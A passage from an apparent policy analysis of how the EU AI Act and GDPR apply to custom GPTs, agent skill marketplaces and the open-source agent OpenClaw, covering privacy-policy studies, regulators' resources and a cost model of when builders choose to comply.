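The most detailed check of privacy policies covers custom GPTs. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected about 119,000 of them in May 2024 for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. Most were only ChatGPT with extra instructions and some of OpenAI's own tools, but 4.6% contained Actions, which are connections that send data to an outside service. OpenAI requires a privacy policy for every Action. The researchers tried to download the policies of all 4,592 Actions they found, and used a language model to compare the ones they obtained with the data each Action requested.

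The privacy policy was unavailable for about 6% of the Actions. Many of the other policies were useless. Among the texts that recurred most often, 27% were empty and a third belonged to another service, such as Google or GitHub. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that matched the data they collected, although nearly half disclosed more than half of that data. The policy would not open for one GPT that asked users to upload X-rays and sent them to an outside server.

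Some of this is probably due to inexperience. Wu and colleagues found GPTs that still contained the sample Actions from OpenAI's own instructions, including one for a pet shop, and concluded that many developers may be lay users. Developers who overlook leftover samples in their product are unlikely to have read the GDPR.

Other studies point the same way, with some exceptions:

- *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) could open the privacy policies of 92 out of 109 outside services that GPTs used. One of the failed links was a placeholder that the developer had never replaced.
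- *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) found only 18 GPTs out of 1,293 that seemed to collect data they did not need. This is a milder result, but needless collection is a different fault from undisclosed collection.
- Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPrivus*, examined 726 skills. Of the 563 that handled personal data, their software flagged 307 for at least one possible privacy violation, such as sending data to an unexpected recipient.
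- *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) read the policies of companion apps, including Replika. Two others, Linky and Nomi, left out information about users' rights that the GDPR requires and reserved the right to use data for "any purpose".

Ordinary apps have similar faults. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 2,187 Spanish apps with the data the apps sent, and found that 22.5% of the policies left out at least one type of data the app sent. Most of the omissions were technical details such as the phone's model. The GPT figures look much worse, but part of the gap may come from the methods, since the GPT study relied on descriptions of data and the app study on network traffic.

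A regulator could not treat any of these numbers as a count of breaches, because many of the developers may never have aimed their products at the Union and the detection software makes mistakes. In a manual check of Wu and colleagues' results, about one in seven of the reported inconsistencies was wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of the *SkillPrivus* judgments they could resolve, but the agreement was only modest after allowing for chance. Security scanners make mistakes too. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined. In a smaller sample, each caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that human experts thought needed review. Officials could use an automated sweep to narrow down the cases, but they would still have to review the remaining ones themselves.

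A regulator would then need the owner's name. On ClawHub, 99.8% of listings show an owner, but the owner is only an account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that no skill marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity. In early 2026, security researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and nothing distinguished them beforehand from honest newcomers. A regulator could ask the store for an account's email address, which might identify a careless hobbyist but not attackers like these.

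### OpenClaw, an agent without a conventional vendor

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot, came out in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026). It is open source, so anyone may download, change and run it. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, use online accounts and act without waiting for an instruction. It became very popular in early 2026, just after the cut-off date for the AI Agent Index.

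In the usual chain, the AI Act gives most of the duties to a provider, such as the Belgrade company. With OpenClaw, the project's maintainers come closest to that role because they develop the system and release it under its name. But a provider must supply its system in the course of business, and volunteers who publish code may not meet that condition.

Even if they do, Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by Article 50, on transparency. The Article 50 exception narrows the exemption considerably. An agent that emails strangers for its user interacts with people and generates text, and Article 50 deals with both. The maintainers could argue that they built OpenClaw to serve its user, who knows that it is AI. No court or authority seems to have settled the point.

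The person who runs OpenClaw may have no duties either. Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations of deployers. The GDPR has a similar exemption for personal and household activities.

| Who does what | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist sorts her private mail | No duties as deployer | Probably exempt |
| Dentist answers patients with it | Deployer | Controller, including for health data |
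| Dentist sets it up to rank applicants for a job | Deployer, and perhaps provider of a high-risk system | Controller |
| Belgrade company rents it out under its own brand | Provider | Controller or processor |
| Hobbyist publishes a skill for it | Probably no role | None, if no data reaches the hobbyist |

The third row follows from the rule that whoever changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. A dentist who wants an agent to act as a receptionist could therefore have a provider's duties from December 2027, and would be very unlikely to know it. In the fourth row, the Belgrade company could not rely on the open-source exemption, because it would be selling its own service. Under the Act's recitals, the open-source exceptions also do not cover components supplied for money.

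Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR has no exemption for open-source software, but it regulates only those who use personal data or decide how others use it. It therefore doesn't cover maintainers who publish code and never receive users' messages. As a result, a data protection authority worried about OpenClaw can give orders to hardly anyone.

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch authority instead issued a warning about data breaches, account takeovers and outsiders gaining control of computers, as PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* (2026) reports. The danger comes from the access users grant, which can include their email, files and online services. The authority told people and companies not to use such agents on sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). The advice is sound but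 not binding, though a company that ignored it and then lost customers' data would find it harder to claim it had taken proper care.

The Dutch government pointed to the AI Act's rules for model companies in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the government thought that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to operate other software might create such risks. It added that the Digital Services Act might also be relevant. Relying on model companies makes sense when users connect OpenClaw to a large company's model, because that company has an address and a representative in the Union, but it helps less when a user runs a downloaded model at home.

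### How data protection authorities find cases

Authorities often learn about a product from the press or a consumer group, as the Garante did with Replika and DeepSeek. They also run planned inspections. Austria's authority chooses a sector each year, such as banks, hospitals or insurers, and checks how organisations in it apply selected parts of the GDPR, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Austria* (2026). For 2025 it chose the regional police. Such inspections start from organisations the authority already knows, so they might uncover a wrapper that a hospital uses, but would not uncover a consumer app from Belgrade.

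The Austrian authority has about 70 employees for a country of some nine million people. CMS describes it as small to medium-sized compared with other authorities. Its budget fell from about €6.1 million in 2025 to €5.9 million in 2026, and new tasks under the AI Act and a freedom of information law are forcing it to scale down its data protection work. Reading every ClawHub listing, at an hour per listing, would occupy all 70 employees full time for about seven months.

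In 2024 the authority completed 214 fining procedures, and 62 ended in fines that totalled about €1.7 million. The average fine was about €27,000, but CMS counts one of €15,200 among the year's highest, so a few much larger fines probably made up most of the total. The €15,200 fine went to a media company that had ignored repeated requests to comment on complaints, so companies within the authority's reach can be fined for not responding.

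These totals do not show how many of the fined companies were small or foreign. The authority publishes only some of its decisions and removes the names. In some years most cases did not concern companies. All procedures completed in 2022, for example, were against individuals, because the authority was waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on when it could fine companies directly.

If half a million businesses in Austria handle personal data, and each of the 62 fines in 2024 went to a different one, the chance of being fined that year was roughly one in 8,000. It was presumably even lower for a foreign builder with few Austrian users.

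The chance that a regulator finds an agent also varies with the product. An authority that relies on complaints will mostly hear about products that people can identify as the cause of their problem. A shopper who argues with "Anna" about a refund may suspect that Anna is software, but an applicant rejected by a CV screener usually receives a letter from the employer and may not suspect that software was involved. The CV screener may well produce fewer complaints even though it is more harmful.

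### When compliance pays

Suppose a builder cares only about money. It complies with a rule when

p × F + L > C

where p is the yearly chance of a fine, F is the fine, L is the value of the sales it can expect to lose in a year by not complying, and C is the yearly cost of compliance.

For the Belgrade company, F is at most €18,000 for most breaches of the AI Act. If p is 1%, about 80 times the rough Austrian rate, the expected fine is €180 a year. That may be enough to justify adding the customer-service agent's disclosure line. If the line costs €100 in a developer's time, a purely selfish founder would add it. If p is 0.1%, the expected fine falls to €18, and the founder would leave the line out because it costs more than the fine it avoids.

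The high-risk duties for the CV-screening agent cost far more, at an assumed €40,000 a year. Each German customer pays an assumed €2,000 a month, or €24,000 a year.

| What the company expects to lose | L | p × F + L | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | €0 | €180 | Ignore the rules |
| A 1% chance of a ban on German sales worth €400,000 | €4,000 | €4,180 | Ignore the rules |
| One customer that asks for documents | €24,000 | €24,180 | Ignore the rules |
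| Two such customers | €48,000 | €48,180 | Comply |

With L at zero, more inspectors would not change the result, because fines for small firms are capped. Even if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine every year, it would pay €18,000 to avoid costs of €40,000. But it should comply once it stands to lose a little under €40,000 in sales, which is less than 7% of its turnover. Two personnel departments that insist on seeing a technical file can create that incentive without involving the market surveillance authority.

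The result depends on customers asking. Subscribers to the inbox agent rarely will, so L is close to zero for that product and the builder's decision depends almost entirely on the fine. Under the GDPR, an average Austrian fine of €27,000 and a 1% annual chance of being fined (p) give an expected fine of €270 a year. The GDPR's maximum fine is far higher, but it matters only if the builder believes an authority might impose it.

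This model omits several factors, some of which strengthen the case for complying and some of which weaken it. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because the builder no longer pays to serve the customers who leave. A foreign builder may also never pay its fine. If authorities collected one such fine in ten, the €180 would fall to €18. The builder can also wait, since an authority normally lets a company correct a fault before fining it. Waiting works well for a missing line of text but badly for a CV screener, because two founders cannot produce a risk assessment, test results and a technical file in the few weeks an authority allows.

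Other omissions make compliance look worse than it is. Part of C is a one-off cost, and the documents may win new customers as well as keep old ones. Testing may reveal a fault before it leads to a lawsuit. A builder that breaks the AI Act may also be breaking the GDPR, and so risk several fines and claims for damages. Many founders obey the law on principle, or because they overestimate the chance of being caught.

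The formula also counts only the builder's own costs. It includes harm to a rejected applicant only if she complains or the employer takes its business elsewhere. If neither happens, ignoring the rules can be the cheapest choice for the builder, however many people its agent wrongly rejects.
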